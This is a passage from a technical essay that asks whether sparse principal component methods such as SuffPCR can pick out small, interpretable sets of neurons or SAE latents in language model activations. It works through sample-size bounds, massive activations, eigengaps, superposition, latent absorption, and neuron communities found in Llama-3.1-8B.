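Real data may have no row-sparse subspace, or no eigengap to define one. Lei and Vu therefore also studied what FPS achieves without assuming either, which they call agnostic inference. If there is no true list of variables to find, we can still ask how much variance the FPS solution captures.

They analysed a version of FPS that limits the total size of the entries of $H$ to $R$ instead of penalising it. For every $R$, some penalty $\lambda$ gives the same answer. If $\hat H$ is the estimate from the sample and $H_R$ is the best choice under the same limit for the whole population, then with probability at least $1 - 2/p^2$,

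$$\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma\hat H) \;\ge\; \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma H_R) - c\,R\,\ell_1\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n}}.$$

The two traces measure the variance captured in new data, and $c$ is a constant. If $R$ is at least $ds$, then $H_R$ captures at least as much variance as any $d$-dimensional subspace that uses at most $s$ variables. So FPS does nearly as well as the best such subspace, even if the full principal subspace uses every variable. The result still requires independent examples with sub-Gaussian tails.

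If every entry of the sample covariance matrix is within $\epsilon$ of its true value, then the variance that any allowed $H$ captures in the sample is within $R\epsilon$ of the true variance it captures. FPS picks the allowed $H$ that captures the most variance in the sample, so the true variance it captures is within $2R\epsilon$ of the best that any allowed $H$ achieves.

The guarantee is informative only if the possible loss is smaller than the total variance of the selected variables. For the leukaemia data, with $d = 3$, 116 patients and the 75 genes that SuffPCR selected on average, the largest error in any correlation is probably close to 0.5, so the possible loss is more than 200. The 75 standardised genes have a total variance of only 75, so the guarantee is uninformative. For 50 neurons out of 16,384, with $d = 5$ and a million activation vectors, the largest error would be about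 0.006 if the vectors were independent and normally distributed. The possible loss would then be about 3, out of a total variance of 50.

This guarantee is about variance, so it holds even when SuffPCR is useless for prediction. In the example where $y$ depended only on $x_3$, the plane of $x_1$ and $x_2$ captured as much variance as any plane could. The list of selected neurons may also be arbitrary. If $d = 1$ and the leading directions of two separate groups of 50 neurons capture equal variance, a new sample could change which group FPS selects.

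The result also applies to $\hat H$ before SuffPCR removes the small rows, so the final list could capture less variance. But a researcher can measure this loss. Lei and Vu suggest using cross-validation to estimate the captured variance and choose the penalty. For activations, this would require only held-out vectors, without labels.

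## Do neural network activations meet those assumptions?

Activations easily meet the assumption about sample size, which the gene data fell far short of meeting. The other assumptions are harder to meet, and whether activations do so depends on which variables are used (MLP neurons, residual-stream coordinates or SAE latents).

### Enough tokens

Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from 2024, has 4,096 residual-stream coordinates and 14,336 neurons in each layer, and researchers have published SAEs for it with 131,072 latents. Suppose, as before, that a five-dimensional principal subspace involves 50 variables. The inequality in A6 then requires about 21,000 examples for the coordinates, 24,000 for the neurons and 30,000 for the latents, up to an unknown constant factor. The total number of variables matters little because it enters through a logarithm, but the number that the subspace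 involves matters much more. If the subspace involved 500 neurons, the requirement would be 2.4 million examples, and if it involved all 14,336, about 2 billion.

Getting the list right takes more data than predicting well. With $s = 50$, $d = 5$ and $p = 14{,}336$, the stricter bound on the number of mistakes, $4s^4\log p/(d^2n)$, falls below 1 only after about 9.6 million examples, again up to a constant. Collecting that many is feasible because every token supplies an example and the subspace step needs no labels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* used five million tokens of Wikipedia text for each of its ten language models.

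However, tokens from the same text are not independent. Each entry of the covariance matrix is an average over tokens. If the terms in that average have correlation $\rho$ within each text of $m$ tokens, the variance of the average grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For texts of 128 tokens and $\rho = 0.1$, the factor is 13.7, so the researcher needs about 330,000 tokens instead of 24,000. In the worst case, each text counts as one example, and the researcher needs 24,000 texts, or about 3 million tokens, which is still a small data set by the standards of language models.

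It matters more that the unlabelled tokens resemble the labelled ones. The theorems assume that all examples come from one population. A subspace estimated from Wikipedia may omit directions along which activations vary mainly in emails or computer code, and a larger sample of Wikipedia would not recover them.

### Sparse in which coordinates?

A5 requires the principal subspace to involve few variables, and this property depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the leading direction in a four-variable data set is $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. The rotation

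$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

turns it into $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The variance along the direction and the eigengap stay the same, but the number of nonzero rows rises from one to four. In the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, a similar rotation could spread one coordinate evenly over all 4,096, giving each row a squared length of 0.00024. No cutoff could then separate relevant rows from irrelevant ones.

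One can rotate the residual stream without changing what the network computes, so nothing in the architecture favours a row-sparse subspace there. Training may still favour some coordinates. Caples notes in a LessWrong post that the scale of residual-stream coordinates varies widely, although mathematical accounts of the transformer predict no such differences. Researchers at Anthropic ruled out several causes and were left with the hypothesis that the Adam optimizer is responsible, because it rescales the training updates for each coordinate separately. Sparse directions in the residual stream are therefore possible, but they may reflect how the network was trained more than any concept.

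MLP neurons are better candidates because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) tests how much this matters in Llama-3.1-8B. It looks for the smallest set of units that preserves the model's preference for the correct verb, such as "are" after "The parents", when every other unit is held at its average value. It compares the neurons' activations with the MLP's output, which is a linear function of those activations but has no privileged basis. The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of output dimensions. With a better method for ranking units, about 200 neurons preserved the preference almost perfectly, which is comparable to the best results with SAE latents.

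This is strong evidence that sparsity is more plausible for neurons than for coordinates of the residual stream. But the sets span all the model's layers, and Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons by their effect on the output, while SuffPCR ranks neurons by how they vary together. A neuron can be essential for choosing a verb and still contribute almost nothing to the leading directions of variance.

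### Are neurons meaningful variables?

A short list of neurons is useful only if a person can interpret them. For several years, most researchers doubted that people could, because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. A 2023 OpenAI project counted only about 1.7 per cent of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata, who founded that project, now takes nearly the opposite view. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Cammarata argues that most apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's role branches out during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and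 eventually the phrase "do it yourself". The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and its percentages come from preliminary audits that depend on what counts as one job.

If a neuron's positive activations indicate one concept and its negative activations another, linear regression must still give both the same weight. It therefore treats an increase in one concept as a decrease in the other.

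Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions on two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that a model's knowledge of a fact is usually spread over many neurons, though most of these represent related concepts.

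A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), selected neurons without labelled examples and tested them as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labels. A few well-chosen neurons therefore carry useful information about at least some concepts, but not all the information that a trained probe can find.

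It is less clear how many neurons a model needs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, or around 4,600 in each of the largest model's layers.

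Neither result gives $s$, the number of variables in the principal subspace. Thousands of neurons could be active on every token while only 50 of them contribute to the leading directions. Or only 50 could be active on each token, but a different 50 every time, so that the leading directions involve nearly all the neurons.

There is some reason to expect the second problem. When $m$ standardised neurons have an average correlation of $r$, the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is at least $1 + (m-1)r$. An earlier study found an average correlation of 0.24 among neurons selective for the same semantic role. Fifty neurons with that correlation would have a shared direction with variance of at least 12.8. But if all 14,336 neurons in a layer had an average correlation of 0.01, for example because they all respond slightly to position in the text, the leading direction would have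 a variance of at least 144. The leading direction would then be dense, and A5 would fail.

SuffPCR might still find the 50 neurons. Suppose every pair among them has a correlation of 0.24 and the penalty $\lambda$ is 0.1. The group's shared direction scores $12.8 - 0.1 \times 50 = 7.8$ in the FPS objective, while an even combination of all the neurons scores far below zero. The method would return a usable list of neurons, although the theorems would not apply because the group is not the true principal subspace. The agnostic guarantee from Lei and Vu covers this case, since it does not require the leading directions to be sparse.

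### Massive activations

A different problem arises in the residual stream of many language models, where a few coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Early MLPs write these values, which are called massive activations. The values create attention sinks, tokens that receive much of the attention from later tokens whatever the text is about.

A simple model shows how they affect SuffPCR. Suppose three of 4,096 coordinates take the value 1,000 on the same 2 per cent of tokens, and every coordinate otherwise varies independently with variance 1. Each of the three coordinates then has a variance of about 19,600, and the direction they share accounts for 93 per cent of the total. This direction stands out clearly from the noise, which has the same variance in every coordinate. It also involves only three variables, each with a squared row length of one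 third, so it satisfies A4 and A5 almost perfectly. But it only indicates whether a token is one of the 2 per cent, so a probe restricted to it would miss almost every concept.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found first principal components this dominant in real models. The table below shows results for six of these models, all from a middle layer of the residual stream. The probes classified texts by sentiment, topic or emotion, and the accuracies are averages over four data sets.

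| Model | Variance along first component | The same, without each text's first token | Accuracy, full activations | Accuracy, first component removed | Accuracy, first component alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 38.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% | 38.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 38.4% |
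| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 86.2% | 86.3% | 38.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 39.7% |

Random guessing would average about 35 per cent if the classes were balanced, so the first component is almost useless for these tasks. A probe on one well-chosen SAE latent averaged between 56 and 63 per cent, so the component's poor result is not simply due to its being a single number. However, the probes used activations averaged over up to 64 tokens, including the first. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the first token dominates the component, so the component's average may mostly measure how long the text is.

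Other tests in the same study support the result without averaging over a text. In eight models, the first component explained at most 1.4 per cent of the variance in how common the current token is, while the full activations explained more than 91 per cent. The first component explained more of the variance in a token's position, between 17 and 26 per cent.

So for most concepts, using only the first component strongly violates the unlisted assumption that the true coefficients lie in the principal subspace. A researcher who set $d = 1$ on raw activations would estimate the direction precisely, but the resulting probe would barely work.

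The network nevertheless depends on this component. When the researchers held it at its average value in Qwen-2.5-7B, the model's loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4, effectively destroying its ability to predict text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose from 2.6 to 4.6, but it returned to 2.6 when they used a separate average for each position. Llama needed the component, but not its variation between texts at the same position. A large effect from removing a direction therefore doesn't show that the direction represents the concept being probed.

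### Is there an eigengap?

SuffPCR could capture more than the massive activations if it kept more than one component, but that would make the factor $\ell_1/\delta$ in the error bound, where $\delta$ is the eigengap, very large. In layer 6 of Pythia-160M, the first component accounts for 92.4 per cent of the variance and the second for 0.69 per cent. With $d = 1$, the factor is close to 1. With $d = 2$, the eigengap can't exceed the variance of the second component, so the factor is at least 134. The error bound squares this factor, so keeping the bound the same would take about 18,000 times as many tokens.

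The dominant component arises during training. In untrained copies of Pythia-160M, the first component explained no more than about 5 per cent of the variance in any layer. In the trained model, it explained 5 per cent in the initial token representations, 21 per cent in layer 1, 93 per cent in layer 3 and 6 per cent after the final normalisation. So activations from different layers of the same model could give very different subspaces.

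Beyond the first component, the variance is spread widely. In the nine models the study tested, the next 64 components together captured between 26 and 66 per cent of the remaining variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, they captured 31 per cent, leaving 69 per cent for the other 4,031 directions. The study doesn't report each component's variance, so there could be a useful gap between the variances of two consecutive components. But the 63 gaps from the second component to the sixty-fifth add up to less than the second component's variance, so most of them must be small.

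Without a clear gap, the weaker directions could be different in a new sample, which would also change much of the list of variables, even if the predictions barely changed.

These measurements all come from the residual stream. MLP neurons could have a very different spectrum, because the linear map from the neurons to the stream can turn many different patterns of neuron activity into similar outputs.

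### What standardising changes

SuffPCR standardises the variables first, so coordinates with large values no longer count for more. In the example with three massive coordinates, each would then have a variance of 1. Their shared direction would have a variance of 3 out of a total of 4,096, so its share would fall from 93 per cent to 0.07 per cent.

But the three coordinates would still all rise on the same 2 per cent of tokens, so their correlations would remain close to 1. FPS selects correlated variables, and these would be the only correlated variables in the table, so SuffPCR with $d = 1$ would select the same three coordinates as before. Another group would replace them only if its shared direction had a variance above 3, as it would for 50 neurons with correlations of 0.24.

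Massive tokens could also affect the other coordinates. Suppose that on the same 2 per cent of tokens, every other coordinate shifts up or down by 10, ten times its usual standard deviation. This adds 1.96 to each coordinate's variance, so any two of these coordinates have a correlation of $1.96/2.96 = 0.66$ in absolute value. Even after standardising, the leading direction would account for about two thirds of the variance and involve every coordinate. Standardising therefore helps if massive activations are confined to a few coordinates, but not if they come with smaller shifts in all the others.

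Dropping the massive tokens is more direct. Excluding the first token of each text reduced the first component's share to 4 per cent or less in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, but made little difference in the Pythia and Qwen models (see table). Small details of text preparation also matter. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share stayed at 91 per cent when the researchers left out the usual marker at the start of each text.

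Researchers can filter out massive tokens by the length of their activation vectors, without knowing where the tokens are. In Qwen3-8B, a related model, removing the 0.8 per cent of tokens whose activation vectors were more than ten times the typical length cut the first component's share in layer 7 from 99.7 to 2.9 per cent. The filter makes the spectrum much flatter but doesn't create an eigengap.

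### Latents that fire together for the wrong reason

Each SAE latent has its own direction in a learned dictionary, so A5 is at least meaningful for latents. But an SAE trained on activations that include massive tokens has to reconstruct them, which produces groups of latents that SuffPCR could easily misidentify as a concept.

The SAEs in the massive activations study usually divided the first component among 38 to 106 latents, although a single latent could represent it. These SAEs used up to 64 latents on each token. Each latent that shares the first component points partly along it and partly in some other direction, and the other parts cancel when the latents fire together. GPT-2's SAEs had about 67 latents at least slightly aligned with the first component. About 63 of these were active at once on massive tokens, compared with an average of about three on ordinary tokens.

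These latents are few and probably highly correlated, since their activations must be far larger on massive tokens than elsewhere. SuffPCR would probably select them, but they would be a poor basis for further study, because the latents that divide up the first component change almost completely each time the SAE is trained. Between 0 and 2.6 per cent had a close match in an SAE trained from a different random starting point, compared with roughly half of all latents.

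The researchers largely prevented this by removing the first component before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. Among the 50 latents with the largest effect on the model's loss, the share with a close match in another run rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent in the affected models.

### Heavy tails

A2 assumes that the variables are jointly normal, but neither neuron activations nor latent activations are. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Covariance gives extreme values extra weight, so it may emphasise the part of a neuron's activity that matters most. But this extra weight also means that a few tokens can determine an estimated correlation.

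The problem is worse for latents, which are exactly zero on most tokens. Suppose each latent is active on one token in 1,000, always at the same strength. An active latent is then about 32 standard deviations above its mean. In a sample of 29,500 tokens, roughly the number that A6 requires for 131,072 latents, each latent is active about 30 times. With more than 8 billion pairs of latents, some unrelated pairs will be active together on five tokens by chance. Such a pair has a sample correlation of about 0.17, whereas the largest chance correlation in normal data would be about 0.04. FPS would need a penalty above 0.17 to ignore these chance correlations, and would then miss any real group with weaker correlations.

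More data largely solves this problem too. With a million tokens, the largest chance correlation between these latents would be about 0.011, compared with 0.007 for normal data. Latents that are active on one token in a million would need far more tokens. The rank-based version of FPS, which needs no assumption about tails, suits neurons better than latents. It compares pairs of tokens, and two unrelated latents that are each active on one token in 1,000 would both differ between the two tokens in only about four of every million pairs.

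### What superposition does to principal components

Cammarata disputes that networks use much superposition. If they do, SuffPCR can't fully separate the concepts because it is linear, and its leading components may not correspond to any single concept.

Suppose three independent concepts with variance 1 share two dimensions, and their unit directions $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are 120 degrees apart. The activations $h = f_1w_1 + f_2w_2 + f_3w_3$ then have variance 1.5 in every direction, so there is no eigengap and the first principal component is arbitrary. Even the best linear probe that uses both dimensions explains only two thirds of the variance in $f_1$, because the other two concepts interfere. In general, when $m$ independent concepts with equal variance spread evenly over $k$ dimensions, the best linear probe explains $k/m$ of the variance in each. The earlier example of two concepts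 sharing one number is the case $k/m = 1/2$.

Correlated concepts create an eigengap, but not necessarily a useful one. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ have a correlation of 0.5, the variance becomes 1.75 along $w_1 + w_2$ and 0.75 in the perpendicular direction, so the first component is now well defined. But the three directions sum to zero, so $w_1 + w_2$ is exactly opposite to $w_3$. The coordinate along it is $\tfrac12 f_1 + \tfrac12 f_2 - f_3$, which explains 57 per cent of the variance in $f_3$ and only 32 per cent in each of $f_1$ and $f_2$. Someone who interpreted the component from its correlations would probably conclude that $f_3$ was the opposite of the other two, although it is independent of both.

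Trained networks may arrange concepts more sensibly than this. In the toy autoencoders that Prieto and colleagues trained on word co-occurrence, severe compression led related words to have similar directions. The variances of these words then add up along a common direction, which makes that direction more likely to be among the leading components. This could help SuffPCR if the concept of interest is the whole category, but a probe for a single member would do less well.

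Suppose, for example, that each text mentions one month, all twelve are equally likely, and the months are evenly spaced around a circle in two dimensions. Both dimensions have equal variance, so SuffPCR should keep both or neither. If it keeps both, the best linear predictor of whether the month is December explains only 18 per cent of the variance. Logistic regression can still separate December from the other months, because December scores 1 and every other month scores at most 0.87, but even modest noise would blur the difference.

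Rare concepts also tend to add little variance to the activations. If a concept is present in a fraction $\pi$ of tokens and shifts the activations by a distance $a$, it adds a variance of $a^2\pi(1-\pi)$ along its direction. A concept present in one token in 1,000 would have to shift the activations about 16 times as far as one present in half of all tokens to add the same variance. Superposition works best for rare concepts, so principal components are most likely to leave out the concepts that networks are most likely to store in superposition.

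## Can the method find groups of neurons that nobody has labelled?

SuffPCR found two unlabelled groups of related genes in the lymphoma data. Researchers have recently found thousands of groups of neurons that work together in neural networks. But the neurons in these groups are often related by their effect on the output, while SuffPCR looks only for correlated activity.

### What SuffPCR treats as a group

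In SuffPCR, a group is a set of variables that depend on the hidden factors in the same way, so their rows in $V_d$ are nearly identical. In the main simulation, Ding and colleagues created each group by repeating one row five times. Identical rows have the same length, so the cutoff keeps or removes all five variables together.

SuffPCR returns a single list of variables, which doesn't show which ones belong together. A researcher can work this out from $H = V_dV_d^\top$, because $H_{ij}$ is the dot product of rows $i$ and $j$ of $V_d$. The simulation has as many groups as dimensions, which makes rows from different groups perpendicular. $H_{ij}$ is therefore 0.2 for two variables in the same group and 0 otherwise, even if the groups are correlated. With more groups than dimensions, rows from different groups can't all be perpendicular, and $H$ no longer separates the groups cleanly.

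Neurons that share a role are much less alike than these simulated variables. Their rows will differ in length, so the cutoff may keep some members of a group and drop others.

SuffPCR also favours large groups. The 50 neurons in the earlier example, with correlations of 0.24, had a shared direction with variance 12.8. For six neurons with correlations of 0.5, that variance would be only 3.5. A three-dimensional subspace can capture at most three unrelated groups, so SuffPCR would miss the six neurons if there were three large groups.

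### Groups that share an effect

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for groups of MLP neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and gave each neuron the score

$$\left|h\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial h}\right|,$$

where $h$ is the neuron's activation at the last token and $p$ is the probability of the model's top prediction. The score estimates how much the neuron's activity affects that prediction. For each prompt, they kept the five neurons with the highest scores in each layer.

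They then linked pairs of neurons that appeared together in these lists far more often than their individual frequencies would predict. Leiden community detection, a standard algorithm, divided the graph into tightly connected groups called communities. They ran it at six levels of detail and pooled the communities that had at most 128 neurons. The method needs no labels or list of behaviours to look for.

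The test of the communities used another ten million prompts. Within a chosen set of layers, a community passes the test on a prompt if it meets two conditions. Removing the community must change the prediction substantially, and the prediction must be preserved when the only MLP neurons left in those layers are the community and a few "always on" neurons, which are influential on more than a fifth of all prompts. On 10.3 per cent of prompts, at least one community passed.

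A pass accounts only for what the chosen layers contribute, and a single layer is enough for a pass. When Shilov and colleagues required at least 12 layers, coverage fell to 3.3 per cent. In a smaller comparison, the communities covered 9.9 per cent of prompts, and randomly exchanging neurons between them reduced this to 2.9 per cent. So coverage depends on which neurons are grouped together, as well as on how influential each one is.

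Most of the communities perform narrow tasks. A language model sorted them by function and classed 42 per cent as completing common phrases, such as "each other". It classed another 20 per cent as changing the probability of a particular word, usually by lowering it. Only 9 per cent promoted the vocabulary of a topic. Few resemble the broad concepts, such as sentiment or truth, that researchers often want to probe.

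One community helps the model choose a suitable word after the article "an". Its six neurons, one in each of six layers, promote words that start with a vowel. On prompts ending in "an", removing all six changed the probability of the model's top prediction by 0.42 on average. Keeping these six and four always-on neurons, but removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, changed it by only 0.08.

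Shilov and colleagues then tested every subset of the six on 100 prompts, removing all the other MLP neurons in those layers except the always-on ones. The table shows the average KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move from their original values.

| Neurons removed from the community | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
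| Layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

In some communities of neurons, removing any one neuron makes almost no difference because the others compensate, but removing several does a lot of damage. A community that copies names from earlier in the text lacks this redundancy, and removing a single neuron from it raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Would SuffPCR find these communities?

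If a researcher fitted SuffPCR to one layer at a time, it would probably miss the "an" community, because each of the six neurons would be in a different table.

A table of the six layers side by side would have 86,016 columns, and each $p \times p$ matrix would take about 59 gigabytes. The six neurons may well be correlated, since they all matter at the same token. But SuffPCR would group them with any other neurons that respond to "an", even those that don't affect the next word.

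Neurons can also work together without being active at the same time. In the circuit for subject–verb agreement that Arora and colleagues found, some neurons fire on the subject, others on the preposition after it, and others on a later noun. If each row of the table is one token, these neurons look unrelated or slightly negatively correlated.

The number of communities is another difficulty. At one level of detail, 5,281 communities each passed on at least ten prompts. They lie in 30 layers, so an average layer contains neurons from at least 176 of them. The 3 to 15 dimensions that Ding and colleagues used for gene data could capture only a few of these communities.

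Shilov and colleagues also tried choosing neurons by their activations alone, without gradients. Coverage fell from 9.9 per cent to between 2.5 and 2.7 per cent, slightly below that of the shuffled communities. This is the most direct evidence that a method based on activations would miss these groups. But the comparison did not test sparse PCA, because it used only the five highest-scoring neurons per layer on each prompt, while a covariance matrix uses every activation. The shuffled communities also had an advantage, because gradients had already identified their neurons as influential. The result may show that large activations are a poor guide to which neurons matter, rather than that groups of correlated neurons are meaningless.

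### Groups from matrix factorisation

There is more encouraging evidence from a close relative of sparse PCA. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation to MLP activations. It approximates the activations as

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0,$$

where $A$ has one row per neuron and one column per token. Each column of $Z$ is a weighted group of neurons, and $Y$ records how active each group is on each token. The algorithm keeps only the largest 1 per cent of the weights in each column of $Z$, which is about 143 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

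PCA also approximates a table using a few patterns, but its patterns must be perpendicular, and each can appear with either sign. Here the patterns can overlap, and because $Y$ has no negative entries, a group can be active or inactive but can't appear with a negative sign. Each group also has its own list of neurons, whereas SuffPCR produces one short list for the whole subspace. With 100 groups of 143 neurons, the lists could together cover the entire layer, so the success of this method doesn't show that activations have a row-sparse principal subspace.

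Shafran and colleagues first tested whether the groups correspond to concepts. A language model described each group from the texts that activated it most, then wrote new sentences with and without the described concept. More than three quarters of the groups matched the sentences with the concept better than the sentences without it. The groups did about as well as published SAEs, and better than SAEs of the same size trained on the same data.

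They then amplified each group while the model continued the phrase "I think that", and a language model judged whether the text expressed the concept and stayed fluent. The groups outperformed SAEs in every layer tested and often matched or beat directions derived from labelled examples. The scores were low, though, averaging between 0.10 and 0.45 out of 2 in five layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

So groups found from activations alone can influence the output, although this doesn't show that the model normally relies on them. The study also tested fewer than 500 groups at a time, and it left out PCA because earlier work had found PCA worse than SAEs at this kind of task.

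The groups for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the other days' scores.

SuffPCR would find the core more easily than the individual days. Suppose each neuron is on or off, and the days are equally common but rare overall. A core neuron and a neuron that responds only to Monday then have a correlation of about 0.38, and neurons that respond only to different days have a correlation close to zero. If the core neurons are nearly identical, a penalty above 0.38 separates them from the rest. To distinguish Monday from the other days, SuffPCR would need several correlated Monday neurons and a spare dimension. Without these, a probe for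 Monday would mostly detect days of the week in general.

### Latents that never fire together

Several SAE latents may represent parts of one concept without ever firing on the same token. One cause is splitting, in which a broad latent in a small SAE becomes several specific latents in a larger one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines the specific latents as ones that barely overlap but together cover the broad one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with an uppercase "L" in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B.

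One way to detect splits is to add latents to a k-sparse probe one at a time and look for a jump in its F1 score, which requires labels. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) also uses labelled words to find groups of latents. It counts a group as active when at least one member fires, which suits latents that never fire together.

A covariance method would struggle to find such a pair. Suppose two latents each fire on 10 per cent of tokens, always at the same strength and never together. Their correlation is $-0.1/0.9 = -0.11$. After standardisation, their principal directions are

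$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, -1) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1),$$

with variances of 1.11 and 0.89. The broad concept is present when either latent fires, so it lies entirely along the second direction. If the table contains only these two latents and $d = 1$, SuffPCR with a small penalty selects both but uses the first direction, which explains none of the variance in the concept. In a larger table, every unrelated latent has variance 1 and so ranks above the useful direction.

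Marginal screening does much better here. Each latent has a correlation of 0.67 with the concept, so screening finds both, and a regression on the two predicts the concept perfectly. If each latent fired on only one token in 1,000, their correlation with each other would be $-0.001$, which a researcher could hardly distinguish from chance even with a million tokens.

In absorption, a broad latent does not fire on some examples of its concept because a narrower latent represents them. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on most tokens starting with "s" but not on "short". A latent for "short" fires instead and also contributes the "starts with S" direction. Training encourages this because one active latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two.

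Their toy model shows how this changes correlations. A broad concept is present in 25 per cent of examples and a narrow one in 5 per cent, always together with the broad one, so the concepts have a correlation of 0.40. After training, the broad latent fires only when the narrow concept is absent. It therefore fires on 20 per cent of examples and the narrow latent on a separate 5 per cent, which gives a correlation of $-0.11$. A covariance method would find this weak negative correlation even though the narrow concept always implies the broad one.

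Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, traces splitting and absorption to the SAE's training objective. In an idealised SAE, no optimal latent can fire only when another one does. Splitting and absorption both satisfy this condition by making related latents mutually exclusive. Dorrell tested about 3,700 latents of a GPT-2 SAE and found no pair that broke the condition on the SAE's training data. Some pairs broke it on French, German and computer code, so latents that look unrelated in one kind of text may be strongly correlated in another.

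A family of concepts may also collapse into a single latent, which leaves no group of latents to find. *HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) calls this absorption too. Suppose $k$ related concepts are present at once, and a shared latent misses a part of size $\alpha$ in each. Using only the shared latent activates $k-1$ fewer latents but adds an error of $\alpha^2k$, so it gives a lower loss when the penalty per active latent exceeds $\alpha^2k/(k-1)$. For $\alpha = 0.5$, this threshold is 0.5 for two concepts and 0.28 for ten.

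Hedging, where an SAE with too few latents blends correlated concepts, is also hard to detect from covariances because the mixing happens inside one latent. *Feature Hedging* found some hedging even in SAEs with 65,536 latents, and widening an SAE makes absorption worse. According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), allowing too many or too few latents to be active at once also mixes correlated concepts. At most, a covariance method might detect a correlation between latents that include the same missing concept. If two latents each include it at quarter strength, this alone gives them a correlation of about 0.06.

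Covariance methods can find latents that fire together, and there seem to be many. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measured the mutual information between whether one latent fired on a sample of text and whether another did. It kept the strongest 1 per cent of these links and applied Leiden community detection, which produced 814 clusters of at least four latents. For latents that rarely fire, the measure mostly detects joint firing. If two latents each fire on 1 per cent of samples, their normalised mutual information is 0.32 when half their firings coincide, but only 0.002 when none do.

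The results also depend on whether each example is a token or a whole text. Suppose two latents each fire on 5 per cent of the tokens in the same tenth of all texts, never on the same token, and nowhere else. Their correlation across tokens is about $-0.005$. But if each row of the table records whether a latent fired anywhere in a text of 100 tokens, the correlation is 0.99. Using whole texts could reveal some split latents, but it would also group them with every other latent for the same topic.

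Better SAEs might help too. *C²R* (2026) reports that training latents to behave more consistently across examples reduces splitting and absorption without worsening reconstruction. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, removing absorption would restore the correlation of 0.40 between the broad and narrow latents, and SuffPCR could detect that correlation.

### Whole groups or single representatives

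When SuffPCR finds a group, it tends to keep every variable in it, while the lasso tends to keep only one. With three groups of five near-copies, SuffPCR would list 15 variables and the lasso three. The lasso's three could be chosen in 125 ways, so if chance determined which copies it kept, two samples would give the same list less than 1 per cent of the time. The longer list would stay the same as long as SuffPCR detected the groups. This fits Xu and colleagues' theorem that no algorithm can be both sparse and stable.

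In the "an" community, keeping only the neurons in layers 5 and 14 gave a KL divergence of 0.07, almost as good as keeping all six neurons. Keeping only those in layers 5 and 12 also worked fairly well, at about 0.2, so even the strongest neuron, in layer 14, can be replaced.

Testing a single representative by intervention can also mislead a researcher. Removing the layer 14 neuron while leaving the rest of its community intact barely changes the prediction, so a researcher who had only that neuron on the list might conclude that the model doesn't use it. Removing the whole community avoids this mistake.

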